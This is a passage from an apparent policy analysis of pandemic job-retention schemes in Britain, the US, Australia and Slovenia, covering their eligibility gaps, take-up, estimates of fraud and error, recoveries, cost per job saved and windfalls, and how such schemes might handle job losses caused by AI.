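Britain's records also determined who could not get help. The government announced a separate scheme for the self-employed on 26 March and opened it on 13 May. It paid 80% of three months' average profits, based on past tax returns, up to £7,500. About 2.6 million self-employed people had claimed by the end of July, but an estimated 1.8 million others were ineligible.

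Most of them, about 1.6 million, failed eligibility tests that ministers had chosen. Some 1.4 million made less than half their income from self-employment, 0.5 million had made no profit, and 0.2 million had profits above £50,000 (some people failed more than one test). Another 0.2 million had started too recently to have filed a tax return. The National Audit Office points out that this group would have been larger if the lockdown had not come two months after the annual filing deadline. Quarterly reporting would shorten the delay before new businesses appear in tax records. HMRC first planned to introduce it in 2019, then postponed it to 2023 and later to April 2026, starting with people on larger incomes.

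The furlough scheme missed up to 1.1 million more people. About 700,000 were company directors who paid themselves largely in dividends, which tax returns do not separate from ordinary investment income. They could claim for any salary, but not for dividends. The other 400,000 were short-term contractors and freelancers who were between payrolls at the cut-off date. That estimate came from ExcludedUK, a campaign group. Some people in all these categories kept working and needed no help.

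The same cut-off excluded recent starters. HMRC first set it at 28 February, and moving it to 19 March brought in at least 200,000 more people. Agency staff could be furloughed only if the agency made the claim, because the business where they worked was not their employer. Eichhorst and colleagues report that short-time work in the 2008–09 recession mainly protected permanent employees, and that temporary workers bore more of the risk of losing their jobs.

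The government later made people who had become self-employed in 2019–20 eligible. It also considered including company owner-managers, but concluded that the risk of fraud was too great without reliable data, according to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022). By the time they closed, the two schemes had supported 11.7 million jobs and 2.9 million self-employed people. The excluded groups were a minority, but they worked in the kinds of arrangement that a payroll system handles worst.

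### What payroll records could reach if AI removed the work

For an employee with a steady job, such as a clerk who has spent two years at an insurer, a payroll-based system could pay out as quickly after a job loss from AI as it did during the pandemic. The tax authority could see that the clerk's pay had stopped and send money within weeks, to the employer or directly to the clerk. But payroll records don't show why pay has stopped, and British returns don't even record a worker's occupation, so a scheme reserved for AI job losses would need other evidence, which would take time to collect.

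The cut-off date would also be harder to copy. The British date, 19 March 2020, protected the scheme from fraud because it fell before anyone knew the rules. Job loss from AI has no equivalent date, and a permanent scheme with published rules would give dishonest employers time to add names to the payroll. The obvious safeguard is a minimum period of employment, but that would exclude people who had only recently started their jobs.

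Freelancers are an even harder case. A translator who loses clients to AI has no employer to make a claim, and the work usually doesn't end on a single date. Suppose the translator's annual profits fall from £24,000 to £10,000 over two years, and a part-time job paying £12,000 makes up most of the difference. Under the 2020 rules, the translator would fail the income test on the latest tax return, because less than half the income now comes from self-employment, but would pass on the average of the last three years. The grant also depended on average profits, so it would shrink each year and stop once the better years dropped out of the average.

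Basing freelancers' grants on past profits is also imprecise. Freelancers have no contracted hours to check, so the British scheme let claimants carry on working. The National Audit Office reports that claimants' profits rose by 14% on average with the grants and would have fallen by 32% without them. Yet the share of claimants in financial difficulty also rose, from 32% to 39%. The scheme overpaid some people and gave others too little, as one would expect if officials knew claimants' past profits but not their current losses.

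The United States reached more of these workers by paying them directly rather than through employers. Its Pandemic Unemployment Assistance programme extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed, independent contractors and gig workers (European Commission, *Labour Market and Wage Developments in Europe*, 2025). Because there was often no employer to confirm a claim, the programme relied heavily on applicants' own statements, which made it more exposed to fraud.

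Job-retention schemes cannot help people whom firms decide not to hire. A graduate who would have joined an insurer's claims department has no job to retain, no past earnings to replace and often no record of unemployment insurance contributions. If employers adjust to AI mostly by hiring fewer beginners, the number of retained jobs will look good even though many of the people affected get nothing.

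### Rules that raised or lowered take-up

Coverage depends on more than eligibility, because in most schemes the employer decides whether to apply. In Britain, 61% of eligible employers claimed. One in five employees who answered the National Audit Office's survey had lost pay or hours without being furloughed.

The European Commission compared the rules of pandemic schemes across EU countries with the share of workers who used them. Use was higher where more types of firms and workers qualified, and where firms needed only a modest cut in hours to qualify. It was lower where the rules banned dismissals or made training compulsory. Higher replacement rates and longer benefit durations had no statistically significant relationship with use.

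These are correlations among 27 countries at most, and harder-hit countries may have chosen broader rules. The Commission suspects this explains why unemployment was initially higher where eligibility was broad. But the pattern makes sense because employers are the ones who apply, and a dismissal ban restricts them, whereas a higher replacement rate mainly benefits workers. In Denmark and Sweden, workers on short-time work kept most of their pay, but firms got less help with their costs, and take-up was low.

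During the pandemic, a training requirement would mostly have delayed support, and most EU schemes did not have one. But in a scheme for AI job loss, training may be the main reason to support workers whose old jobs aren't coming back. Making employers responsible for training could reduce applications, so a government that wants both high take-up and training might do better to pay employers first and arrange the training separately.

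### Permanent schemes since the pandemic

Britain closed its furlough scheme in 2021, although unions have argued for a permanent successor. The European Commission counted 13 EU countries with permanent short-time work schemes by spring 2024, including new ones in Czechia and Slovakia. In 2021, Spain added a mechanism that its government can activate in a recession or when an industry needs to move many workers into other jobs.

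Slovenia revived its pandemic schemes during the energy crisis, according to the EU research agency Eurofound. On 18 June 2025, it passed a permanent job-retention law. The law took effect on 12 July and was one of the reforms Slovenia had to complete to receive EU recovery money, as the Government of Slovenia's *European recovery and resilience funding* explains. Unlike Kurzarbeit, the scheme is normally inactive. Except in natural disasters and similar emergencies, the government must name the industries in temporary difficulty before it can be used.

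Miklavčič and Bošnik's *Claiming partial reimbursement of salary compensation for short-time work* sets out the rules for employers. A firm qualifies if it cannot provide at least 90% of normal work to at least 30% of its staff. It can then cut a full-time employee's week by 5 to 20 hours. The worker gets 80% of normal pay for the lost hours, and the state refunds the firm 60% of that. For example, someone on 2,000 euros a month who works a quarter fewer hours receives 400 euros for the lost hours instead of 500. The state refunds 240 euros of this, and the firm bears the other 160, plus its social contributions.

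The conditions are much stricter than Britain's were. The firm must consult staff representatives and may not dismiss the supported workers while it receives the money or for an equal period afterwards. Workers must take part in training agreed with the employment service. Those employed for less than three months are not eligible. A firm that pays dividends within a year of approval must return everything it received.

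Slovenia's government first activated the scheme on 5 December 2025, for three months (*182nd Regular Session of the Government of the Republic of Slovenia*, 2025), and later extended it to 5 June 2026. In those six months only 34 employers used it, for 1,742 workers, the news site Siol reported in *Po šestih mesecih znan znesek*. It cost about 750,000 euros in total, or 430 euros per worker. The low take-up fits the Commission's finding on training duties and dismissal bans, but only about nine manufacturing industries were eligible, and many firms in them may not have needed help.

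In an October 2025 review, the European Commission described the Slovenian scheme as one that would link support to training for workers affected by digitalisation and automation. In practice, the government has used it for falling orders. It reactivated the scheme on 20 July 2026 for ten manufacturing industries, including textiles, paper, printing and furniture. Primorske novice's *Subvencije za skrajšani delovni čas spet na voljo* (2026) reported that the responsible ministry stressed that these industries' problems came from a temporary drop in orders, not lasting structural weakness. An insurer that had replaced its claims clerks with software would not qualify, because insurance is not on the list. Even if the government added it, the insurer would still be excluded because the law covers only circumstances that employers could not reasonably have prevented.

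## Audits of fraud and error

A scheme that pays within a week has to take much of an employer's claim on trust. Some claims will be wrong through deliberate fraud or through error, such as a bookkeeper miscalculating someone's usual pay. The two can look identical on a claim form, so auditors often estimate them together. The risk of each depends on what the scheme pays for and how much the paying office can check without asking the employer.

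### How employers can cheat

The simplest furlough fraud is to claim for staff who keep working. In May 2020 a British firm could claim £1,600 for a furloughed worker who normally earned £2,000 a month. If that worker carried on working from home for £1,600, the firm got a month's work for nothing. This is hard to detect because payroll returns show what staff were paid but not whether they worked, so honest and false claims look the same. The worker knows the claim is false, but may have agreed to the arrangement or be afraid of losing the job.

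Short-time work makes possible a subtler version of this fraud, in which a firm reports more lost hours than its staff have lost. A firm might claim that ten people are on half hours while they work four days a week. An inspector can't disprove this just by finding someone at a desk, since everyone is supposed to be there some of the time. The evidence is mostly timesheets, which the employer keeps. Delivery notes, machine logs or customers' invoices may contradict them, but checking those takes time.

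Hours worked matter less in auditing a wage subsidy, and revenue matters more. A firm just short of the required fall in revenue can delay its invoices to appear eligible. Later tax returns may reveal the delay, but honest businesses often invoice late too.

A payroll cut-off date like Britain's makes it much harder to claim for invented employees or through shell companies. Without earlier payroll records, an office has to rely on the applicant's own documents to judge whether the employees exist. An employer can also claim for real workers who are idle and keep the money instead of paying them. HMRC pursued cases in which employers appeared not to have paid their staff, even when the amounts were small.

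### How Britain estimated its losses

In October 2022 the National Audit Office reported HMRC's estimate that fraud and error in the furlough scheme and the grants for the self-employed had cost £4.5 billion, or 4.6% of the two schemes' total cost. The estimate ranged from £3.2 billion to £6.3 billion. About half of the £4.5 billion, £2.3 billion, had gone to employers for furloughed staff who were working at the time.

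HMRC based the estimate partly on random enquiries, in which it checked a random sample of furlough claims in detail and scaled up the results. Random selection matters because investigators normally look at suspicious claims, and those reveal little about the rest. But the method works only if the check can detect the offence, and an inspector who examines a payroll months later can seldom tell whether a furloughed employee was working on a particular day. HMRC knew before it began that random enquiries would be weak on this point, and they did detect too few cases.

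HMRC therefore turned to surveys for the number of people who had worked while furloughed. These covered only the first few months of the scheme, when furloughed staff were not allowed to do any work for their employer. HMRC extended the results to the remaining 15 months, adjusting for people who were by then allowed to work part-time. The auditors objected that HMRC had not commissioned a representative survey of employees, which it had itself judged to be the best source of evidence. HMRC replied that a representative sample would have been hard to obtain and that workers might have misunderstood their part-time status. By the time of the audit, memories had faded too far for a new survey to be of much use.

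HMRC added 20% to the fraud and error it had found, to allow for other kinds that the enquiries might have missed. It makes the same allowance when it checks employers' ordinary payroll taxes. If inspectors found £100 of wrong payments, HMRC counted £120, which assumes that they caught five-sixths of the total. If they caught only half, the true figure would be £200. The auditors doubted that the payroll tax allowance suited furlough, because inspectors had decades of experience with payroll taxes and none with furlough.

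Losses to organised crime were the least certain part of the estimate. HMRC's counter-fraud staff thought criminals might have taken around £100 million from the furlough scheme, or 0.15% of its cost. The auditors could not check this figure because it was based on opinion. They also saw a risk that it was too low, since HMRC had not consulted outside experts.

HMRC then ran a second round of random enquiries, which covered furlough claims from the whole life of the scheme. Its last estimate, in *Error and fraud in the COVID-19 schemes* (2023), was £3.5 billion for furlough alone, or 5.1% of spending, with a range of £2.0 billion to £5.4 billion. The auditors' doubts about extrapolation were partly justified, because the estimated rate for the scheme's final months, from April 2021, rose from 2.8% to 4.9%. But those months accounted for only about an eighth of the spending, and the estimate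 for the first year fell slightly, so the total hardly changed. HMRC still had to rely on surveys and other evidence for what its inspectors could not see.

The new enquiries changed the total less than they changed the findings on who was responsible, with very little organised crime and a larger share of honest error. Janet Alexander, HMRC's director of compliance operations, told Parliament that the share due to error was more than 56% (Public Accounts Committee, *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner*, 2026).

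Some of the wrongdoing also resulted from the rules. HMRC found that the rate of fraud and error was highest between March and June 2020, before it allowed part-time furlough, when a single hour's work could make a claim invalid. Strict rules can therefore lead to more recorded fraud than flexible ones, even if employers behave the same way.

### What Britain got back

A much larger figure, £10.9 billion, often appears in discussions of British pandemic fraud. It comes from HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, Tom Hayhoe, and covers fraud and error across all pandemic spending, including business loans and protective equipment for hospitals. HM Treasury's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) put recoveries at £1.8 billion.

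| What the estimate covers | Fraud and error | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Furlough scheme | £3.5 billion | £0.9 billion by March 2025 |
| HMRC's three schemes (furlough, self-employment grants and a restaurant discount) | £5.0 billion | £1.3 billion |
| All British pandemic spending | £10.9 billion | £1.8 billion |

Each row includes the one above it. The exact furlough recovery, £920 million, comes from a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme* (Tomlinson, 2025). It is about a quarter of the central estimate of fraud and error, but the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 45%. Employers also voluntarily returned more than £1 billion of furlough money. HMRC subtracts those repayments before it estimates fraud and error, so they are not part of the £920 million. Many came from large firms that had been entitled to the money but faced public pressure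 to return what they did not need.

HMRC had no legal power to check claims after payment until July 2020. Its main effort, the Taxpayer Protection Taskforce, began in April 2021, a year after the first payments, with a budget of just over £100 million. HMRC first expected the taskforce to recover £800 million to £1 billion. In *Tackling error and fraud in the Covid-19 support schemes* (2022), it cut that estimate to between £525 million and £625 million, saying that fraud and error had proved to be at the lower end of its expectations. But the National Audit Office attributed the cut to complex cases taking longer and yielding less than planned, and to HMRC assigning fewer staff than it intended.

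The taskforce eventually recovered £693 million, nearly seven times its budget. HMRC nevertheless moved the remaining work into its ordinary tax operations in September 2023, because each full-time member of the taskforce was bringing in £270,000, compared with £1.1 million in ordinary tax work. That gap justifies moving inspectors if their number is fixed, but £270,000 is still far more than an inspector is likely to cost. Hayhoe told the Public Accounts Committee that there was a compelling case for spending more on such work.

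Few people were punished for incorrect furlough claims. By March 2022 HMRC had imposed penalties of £1.1 million, equal to 0.5% of the overpayments its checks had identified. HMRC can fine people for carelessness with taxes, but Parliament had not given it that power for furlough claims, so it had to prove deliberate intent. The government had not sought the power because it wanted to be supportive, and Alexander said that HMRC had not wanted to frighten honest employers away from claiming. This argument has some merit in the first month of a lockdown, but it is weaker for an employer making a tenth claim.

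HMRC has also published the names of 195 people who deliberately overclaimed from the furlough or restaurant scheme. In July 2026 it still had more than 50 criminal investigations open. A law passed in December 2025 doubled the time limit for civil claims over pandemic fraud to 12 years, but it does not apply to HMRC, so the old limits still apply to its furlough recoveries.

### Lenders, published names and foreign comparisons

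Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme shows the risk of a government relying on others to check applicants. Launched in May 2020, it lent small businesses £46.5 billion through commercial banks. Borrowers declared their own turnover, and the government guaranteed the whole of each loan, so a bank lost nothing if the borrower had lied. Hayhoe told the committee that some newer banks treated the scheme as a cheap way to win customers. The rules allowed one loan per business, but lenders had paid out about £29 billion by the time they began to share data on applicants.

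Estimates put fraud and error in the loan scheme at up to £2.8 billion, or 6% of lending. That is closer to the 5.1% for furlough than the difference in checks would suggest. But the government's Public Sector Fraud Authority believes the loan figure is too low, because the available checks often miss inflated turnover. Much of the furlough figure is also honest error rather than fraud.

The lenders in the American Paycheck Protection Program also had a government guarantee, which created a similar incentive problem. But as HM Treasury noted, an advantage of the program's forgivable loans was that the government could pursue a firm that had abused the terms for an ordinary debt instead of trying to reclaim a grant. The United States also published the names of firms that received the money. This lets employees, competitors and journalists compare a claim with what they know of the business,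 though it doesn't stop false claims. British officials published no such list for Bounce Back Loans, and Hayhoe recommended openness about grants and loans in future. The drawback is that a struggling firm may not want its customers and creditors to know that it needs help.

Countries are hard to rank by fraud rate because few have produced one. Mark Cheeseman, the head of the Public Sector Fraud Authority, told the committee that he knew of only three countries, Britain, the United States and Canada, that had estimated fraud across their pandemic spending. A country with no published estimate may not have tried to measure its fraud.

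Definitions make an even larger difference. In March 2022 HMRC's criminal investigations into furlough and self-employment grants covered suspected fraud of £13 million, or about 0.013% of the money paid. Its estimate of all fraud and error in the same schemes was more than 300 times as high. A government that counted only suspected crimes under investigation could therefore appear almost free of fraud while losing as much as one that counted every wrong payment. The sums that Germany's agency reclaims after its final checks on Kurzarbeit would measure money recovered, whereas HMRC's estimate was of what it had missed.

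### Controls that did not slow payment

The payroll cut-off date was the most effective control in the British furlough scheme. It took almost no time to apply, and it probably explains why the random enquiries found so little organised crime. Hayhoe found the same pattern across government, with fraud worst where departments dealt with businesses they did not already know.

HMRC also gave every claim a risk score before paying it. Computers compared the claim with earlier payroll data and with lists of suspect organisations and devices linked to past fraud. This screening blocked more than 65,000 claims across HMRC's three schemes and saved £430 million without delaying most payments. Inspectors then used the scores to decide which paid claims to check first. HMRC also drew on more than 40,000 tip-offs from its fraud hotline and, later, on records from the restaurant discount scheme. Those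 records could reveal restaurants that had claimed discounts on many meals while reporting their entire staff as furloughed.

Data matching of this kind takes little work when one agency runs all the schemes. When Arts Council England tried to find out whether theatres and museums had claimed twice for the same costs, it struggled to get timely data from HMRC, even though HMRC had confirmed that sharing the data was legal. The council had to rely on self-reported surveys of applicants. Departments can make data-sharing agreements before a crisis, when they are not under pressure to pay people quickly.

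An additional eligibility test can save money, depending on what it requires. From November 2020, self-employed claimants had to declare a reasonable belief that the pandemic would significantly reduce their profits. For the last grant, in 2021, they also had to report their turnover, and those with smaller falls in turnover received smaller grants. The National Audit Office credited the turnover test with saving up to £2.5 billion, although some people would have stopped claiming anyway as the economy reopened.

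Random checks on the last two grants showed that the test of belief was the largest source of fraud and error in the self-employment scheme. The turnover test was a smaller source than HMRC had expected. Some claimants had no evidence for their belief. HMRC also admitted that it was difficult to prove a belief unfounded, because it had to establish what the person would have earned without a pandemic. Largely as a result, HMRC raised its estimate of fraud and error in the 2021–22 grants from 4.5% to 10.1%.

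An eligibility test can be worthwhile even if it raises the rate of fraud and error. Suppose a scheme pays out £100 million and loses 5% of it, or £5 million, to fraud and error. A new test cuts spending to £60 million, but it confuses some applicants and tempts others to lie, so the rate rises to 8%. The loss falls to £4.8 million, and the government spends £40 million less. A minister judged only on the rate would still have a reason to reject the test.

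Penalties and later audits work best if employers know about them when they claim. Britain settled both after payments had begun. Hayhoe recommended that departments set aside a "clean-up cost" for investigation and recovery at the start of any future emergency programme, and Treasury guidance has encouraged this since April 2026. The taskforce's £100 million was about 0.15% of the money paid in furlough. If the government had reserved that sum in March 2020, it could have sent inspectors out while workers still remembered which weeks they had worked.

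### What would be harder to check with AI

During the pandemic, inspectors could check claims against outside evidence. An empty hotel had no bookings, little revenue and, for part of the time, a legal order to close, so its owner's claim that the receptionist was idle was at least plausible.

When an insurer gives its claims handling to software, these signs disappear. Customers make as many claims as before, the company settles them, and its revenue may well rise. Under the turnover test that worked best for the self-employed, this insurer would not qualify for support, while one that had merely lost customers would. An inspector would have to check the clerks' hours directly.

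Office workers on a fixed salary often have no record of hours beyond their contract. Computer logs measure activity on a machine, which can differ greatly from the hours a person works. They may show almost nothing for a clerk who spends the morning on the telephone, and may show a clerk as busy all day when an AI agent is using the account. The employer also holds the logs and can choose the ones that support its claim. More thorough monitoring would produce better evidence, but the state would then be encouraging employers to watch their staff more closely. Working while furloughed was the largest source of loss in the British scheme, and HMRC could estimate it only by asking people. It would be even harder to detect among office workers who are supposed to be on half hours, often at home.

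A scheme reserved for job losses caused by AI would also have to establish the cause. An insurer with 100 clerks might lose a fifth of its customers in the same year that new AI software cuts the time needed for each claim by a quarter. It would then need only 60 clerks. Counting the software's effect first attributes 25 of the 40 lost jobs to AI and 15 to the loss of customers. Counting the loss of customers first attributes 20 to each. Both calculations are defensible, and an employer would prefer whichever brought in more money. Firms in an ordinary slump would also have a reason to buy some software and attribute their job losses to it.

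Checking whether AI caused a job loss would raise the same difficulty HMRC had with the reasonable belief test, because an inspector must work out what would have happened otherwise. That was hard even when the claimant was a self-employed plumber and everyone could see the pandemic. A large company with its own lawyers and data could defend almost any plausible account of why it needed fewer people.

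A government could avoid the second problem by paying for lost work whatever the cause, and reduce the first by paying only when a job ends completely. But someone who has left the payroll may still be doing the work. A firm could dismiss a clerk on paper, let the clerk collect the benefit, and pay for the same work through a freelance contract. HMRC might not learn about the contract until the clerk's next tax return.

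## Natural experiments on jobs saved and cost per job

An employer can make an honest, accurate claim for a job that would have survived without the scheme. If a hotel would have paid its receptionist through the lockdown anyway, to avoid hiring a new one later, the furlough money goes to the hotel's owner. Inspectors can't identify such payments from records, which don't show what the hotel would have done without the scheme.

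Nobody can tell from total spending how many jobs a scheme saved. Researchers need a comparison group of similar firms or workers that got no help, but few exist where governments tried to help almost everyone. The main studies therefore use natural experiments, which compare similar groups that got different treatment because of a rule or an accident of timing. In the pandemic schemes, the dividing line was usually a firm's size, a worker's length of service or a payroll date.

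### What the schemes cost

| Scheme | Period | Gross cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme (UK) | March 2020 to September 2021 | £68.9 billion | 11.7 million jobs |
| Kurzarbeit (Germany) | 2020 only | About 22.1 billion euros | About 6 million workers at the peak |
| Paycheck Protection Program (US) | April 2020 to mid-2021 | About $800 billion | Firms with 94% of small-business employees |
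| JobKeeper (Australia) | March 2020 to March 2021 | About 89 billion Australian dollars | About a third of all employees |

JobKeeper cost 4.5% of a year's national output, according to the Business Council of Australia's *BCA Submission to the Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment* (2023).

These are gross figures, and tax changes some of them considerably. British furlough pay was taxable, so £15.4 billion came back in income tax and national insurance. That left a net cost of about £54 billion, according to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023). In the United States, tax rules raised the cost, because Congress decided in January 2021 that firms could deduct the wages and rent they had paid with forgiven loans, without counting the loans as income. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022)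 puts the lost revenue at about $100 billion.

### From cost per job supported to cost per job saved

The National Audit Office divided the total cost of the British scheme by the number of jobs it supported and got £5,887 per job. The average furloughed job paid about £16,600 a year, so that amount would cover just over five months of full furlough at 80% of pay.

To turn this into a cost per job saved, one has to assume a windfall share *w*, the proportion of supported jobs that would have survived without the scheme. If windfall jobs cost as much as the others, then

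cost per job saved = cost per job supported / (1 − *w*).

If half the jobs would have survived anyway, the scheme saved 5.85 million jobs at £11,774 each. If 80% would have survived, the same spending saved 2.34 million at £29,435 each.

The cost per job saved is very sensitive to the windfall share when that share is high. It is about £19,600 at a share of 70% and about £58,900 at 90%, so a study that estimated the share at 80%, plus or minus ten percentage points, would leave the cost uncertain by a factor of three.

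How long each job was saved also matters. A job-year is one person's employment for a year, so a scheme that prevents a layoff for six months saves half a job-year. If each saved job in the 80% example would otherwise have disappeared for only six months, the cost per job-year would be double £29,435. Many published figures leave out this adjustment, which makes them hard to compare.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

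Autor and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, which processes wages for over 26 million American workers a month. They compared firms with 401 to 500 employees, just within the Paycheck Protection Program's size limit, with firms that had 501 to 600. Employment fell at the same rate in both groups until the loans began. About a month later, it had fallen by roughly 4 percentage points less in the smaller firms. The gap shrank to under 2 points by July and disappeared by September.

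Some eligible firms had not borrowed, so the effect on those that did was larger, at 4% to 10% in mid-May. The researchers estimated that the loans preserved about 3 million jobs in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.75 million in the fourth. They assumed that the effect then shrank steadily to zero by June 2021, which gave a total of 1.98 million job-years. The $510 billion lent in 2020 therefore works out to $258,000 per job-year. The assumption favours the programme, because they found no statistically significant effect after July 2020.

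Results for a firm with 450 employees are a poor guide to a restaurant with ten, which is more likely to run out of cash. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, those that got loans early had about 12% higher employment five weeks after approval than those still waiting. About two thirds of the difference came from businesses that would otherwise have shut, at least temporarily. Including this larger effect raised the total to 3.0 million job-years saved and cut the cost to $169,000 per job-year.

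The second comparison could mislead, because the firms banks served first may have differed from later borrowers in other ways. Employment in the two groups had followed similar paths before approval, which is reassuring. But the method works only for the first few months, because almost every small firm eventually borrowed.

Autor, Cho and colleagues report in *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (2022) that each year of employment the programme saved cost 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings. Saved jobs paid an average of $58,200 a year including benefits, so $115 billion to $175 billion, or 23% to 34% of the money lent in 2020, went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to the firms' owners, landlords, lenders and suppliers. The rules allowed these payments, and some probably helped firms stay open. But about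 three quarters of the programme's benefits went to the richest fifth of households.

The 2021 loans were better targeted but had less effect. Most went to firms that had already borrowed once, had fewer than 300 employees and had lost significant revenue. When the researchers compared firms on either side of the 300-employee limit, they found no increase in employment. If the $285 billion that Congress provided for 2021 saved no jobs, the cost of the whole programme rises to between $265,000 and $400,000 per job-year. The researchers suggest the money came too late, when the economy was already recovering quickly.

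### JobKeeper

JobKeeper's 12-month rule for casual employees, who have no guaranteed hours, let researchers compare workers instead of firms. *How Many Jobs Did JobKeeper Keep?* (Bishop and Day 2020), a study from Australia's central bank, used the national labour force survey to compare casuals who had 12 to 23 months of service with those who had 6 to 10.

Among people employed in February 2020, 74% of the longer-serving group still had work in May, compared with 67% of the other group. But only about a third of workers who met the personal conditions received JobKeeper, because their employer also had to qualify and enrol. Dividing the seven-point gap by one third gives an effect of about 20 percentage points per recipient, which means about one in five recipients would otherwise have been out of work. With 3.5 million recipients, JobKeeper saved about 700,000 jobs.

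The first six months cost 70 billion Australian dollars, or 100,000 per job saved. If the effect lasted at least six months, the cost was at most 200,000 Australian dollars per job-year. That is about 140,000 US dollars at 2020 exchange rates, still below the range for the Paycheck Protection Program. A University of Melbourne review, which HM Treasury and HMRC cite, estimated a lower annual cost per job, 100,000 to 113,000 Australian dollars, and found that employment was still 812,000 higher after a year.

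The main problem is that Bishop and Day apply a result for casual workers to everyone. Employers can dismiss casuals without notice, so permanent staff may have been less likely to lose their jobs. But JobKeeper also gave employers new powers to cut permanent employees' hours, which may have prevented additional layoffs. As a check, Bishop and Day compared temporary migrants from New Zealand, who could receive JobKeeper, with other temporary migrants, who could not, and found an even larger effect.

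The subsidy may also have helped some workers at the expense of others. Suppose a café can afford only one of its two casuals, so it keeps the one who qualifies for the subsidy of 1,500 dollars a fortnight and dismisses the other. The study would count this as a job saved, although the café would have employed one person anyway. If the subsidy instead left the café with enough money to keep both, the study would undercount the jobs saved. Bishop and Day had no data linking workers to their employers, so they assumed that the two errors cancelled out.

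Their study also stops in July 2020. Nigel Ray's *Independent Evaluation of the JobKeeper Payment* (2023), for the Australian Treasury, covered the scheme's whole life. According to The Canberra Times' *Troubled JobKeeper went on too long, harmed productivity*, a separate study by the e61 Institute credited JobKeeper with preserving up to 800,000 jobs, but found that many of them would have survived anyway and that the benefits dwindled after the first few months.

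### Britain's two estimates

The British government estimates that furlough directly protected about 4 million jobs. It reached this figure in two ways.

Officials compared workers who had started a new job shortly before a payroll cut-off date, which made them eligible for furlough, with similar people who had started too late. In May 2020 the eligible group's employment rate was 2.4 percentage points higher. Its members were only about seven points more likely to have been furloughed at some point (25% compared with 18%), so dividing 2.4 by seven implies that furlough raised a worker's chance of being employed by about 34 percentage points. Applied to nearly 10 million furloughed jobs, that is about 3.4 million jobs saved.

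Small errors in these percentages change the estimate a lot. If the difference in furlough rates were nine points instead of seven, it would fall to about 2.7 million. People who have just started a job may also be the first to lose it in a crisis, so their job losses may overstate the risk to other workers. The method also leaves out jobs that survived because furlough supported spending across the economy, which pushes the estimate down.

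A second comparison, around the cut-off date in autumn 2020, added only 300,000 jobs. The total was therefore 3.7 million.

The other method was to ask employers whether they would have closed or made more redundancies without the scheme. Their answers implied 4.4 million protected jobs, with a margin of error from 3.9 million to 4.8 million. That margin covers only sampling error, not employers' mistakes about what they would have done or their reluctance to admit taking public money they didn't need. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is some reason to believe the figure.

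If the scheme protected 4 million of the 11.7 million jobs, its gross cost was about £17,200 per protected job. But the employment gap in the first comparison had closed by September 2020. If the 3.4 million jobs were saved for an average of four months, that is about 1.1 million job-years. The scheme had cost £43 billion by the end of October, or about £38,000 per job-year. This figure may understate the scheme's value, because the gap also closed when people in the comparison group found new jobs, which may have been worse than the ones they lost.

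Later spending appears to have saved far fewer jobs per pound. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the scheme cost another £20 billion, or £67,000 for each of the 300,000 additional jobs saved. But to avoid double counting, officials left out jobs that furlough had already saved in the spring and might have saved again in the winter.

HM Treasury and HMRC nevertheless conclude that the scheme's benefits to society were about four times its costs, a net benefit of £50 billion. Their calculation treats furlough pay as a transfer from taxpayers to workers, so the only part it counts as a cost is the economic damage done by raising the money, put at 20 pence per pound. Most of the benefit is £58 billion of extra output, estimated using a model in which the economy would have been 1.8% smaller in 2021 without furlough. By a narrower calculation, the scheme cost the public finances £25 billion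 after subtracting savings on Universal Credit and the tax on that extra output.

The four-to-one ratio depends heavily on the model, and the government was evaluating its own policy, although outside reviewers checked a draft. The evaluation also compares the scheme with having no scheme at all. A scheme that paid only firms with a large fall in revenue might have kept most of the benefit for less money. The government designed a more targeted replacement, the Job Support Scheme, but postponed it in October 2020 and never introduced it.

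### How large were the windfalls?

Estimates of the windfall in the British scheme range from 4% to 66%, depending on the definition.

| Who counts as a windfall | Period | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers whose turnover held steady or rose, and who would neither have closed nor cut more jobs | March to October 2020 | 354,000 jobs (3.7%) | £1.5 billion |
| The same, with a small adjustment for firms no longer trading | Whole scheme | 555,000 jobs (4.7%) | £3.3 billion |
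| All employers whose turnover did not fall | March to October 2020 | 15% of employers | About £6.5 billion |
| All jobs that would have survived anyway | Whole scheme | About 7.7 million jobs (66%) | About £45 billion |

The costs assume that these jobs were typical of all furloughed jobs. The last row follows from the estimate of 4 million protected jobs.

The government prefers the definition in the first two rows. Under it, support for a firm whose turnover fell by 5% is not a windfall, even if the firm would have kept all its staff without it. HM Treasury and HMRC argue that such firms still needed help and that their workers might otherwise have lost hours or pay, so they reject the definition in the last row as overly simplistic.

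That is a fair defence of furlough as insurance for incomes. But the last figure is the relevant one for the cost of saving a job, because it includes every payment for a job that was not in danger. Putting 4.7% into the earlier formula would give a cost of £6,177 per job saved, but for that to be right, furlough would have to have saved more than 11 million jobs.

The grants for the self-employed produced more obvious windfalls. HMRC found that 18% of the value of the first three grants, about £3.5 billion, went to people whose turnover had risen, excluding the grant.

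### Switzerland, France and Italy after 2008

The 2008–09 recession offers better comparison groups because support was less universal. In Switzerland, firms had to apply to their canton for short-time work, and some were turned down. Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Short-Time Work and Unemployment in and after the Great Recession*, linked administrative records to compare layoffs, employment and firm survival between successful and unsuccessful applicants.

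The researchers found that most of the workers whose jobs the scheme saved would have been dismissed soon after their employer applied, and that more than a third would have become long-term unemployed. This helps explain why the scheme may have paid for itself. Comparing approved applicants with rejected ones excludes firms that never wanted help, but the result still depends on why officials rejected applications. The scheme would look better than it was if they mostly rejected firms that were beyond saving, and worse if they mostly rejected firms that could manage alone.

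Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux studied the French scheme in the same recession and found that short-time work saved jobs at a low cost per job in firms with a large fall in revenue. In firms with a smaller fall, it cut hours without saving jobs, which made the spending there wasteful. An average across both kinds of firm would hide this difference.

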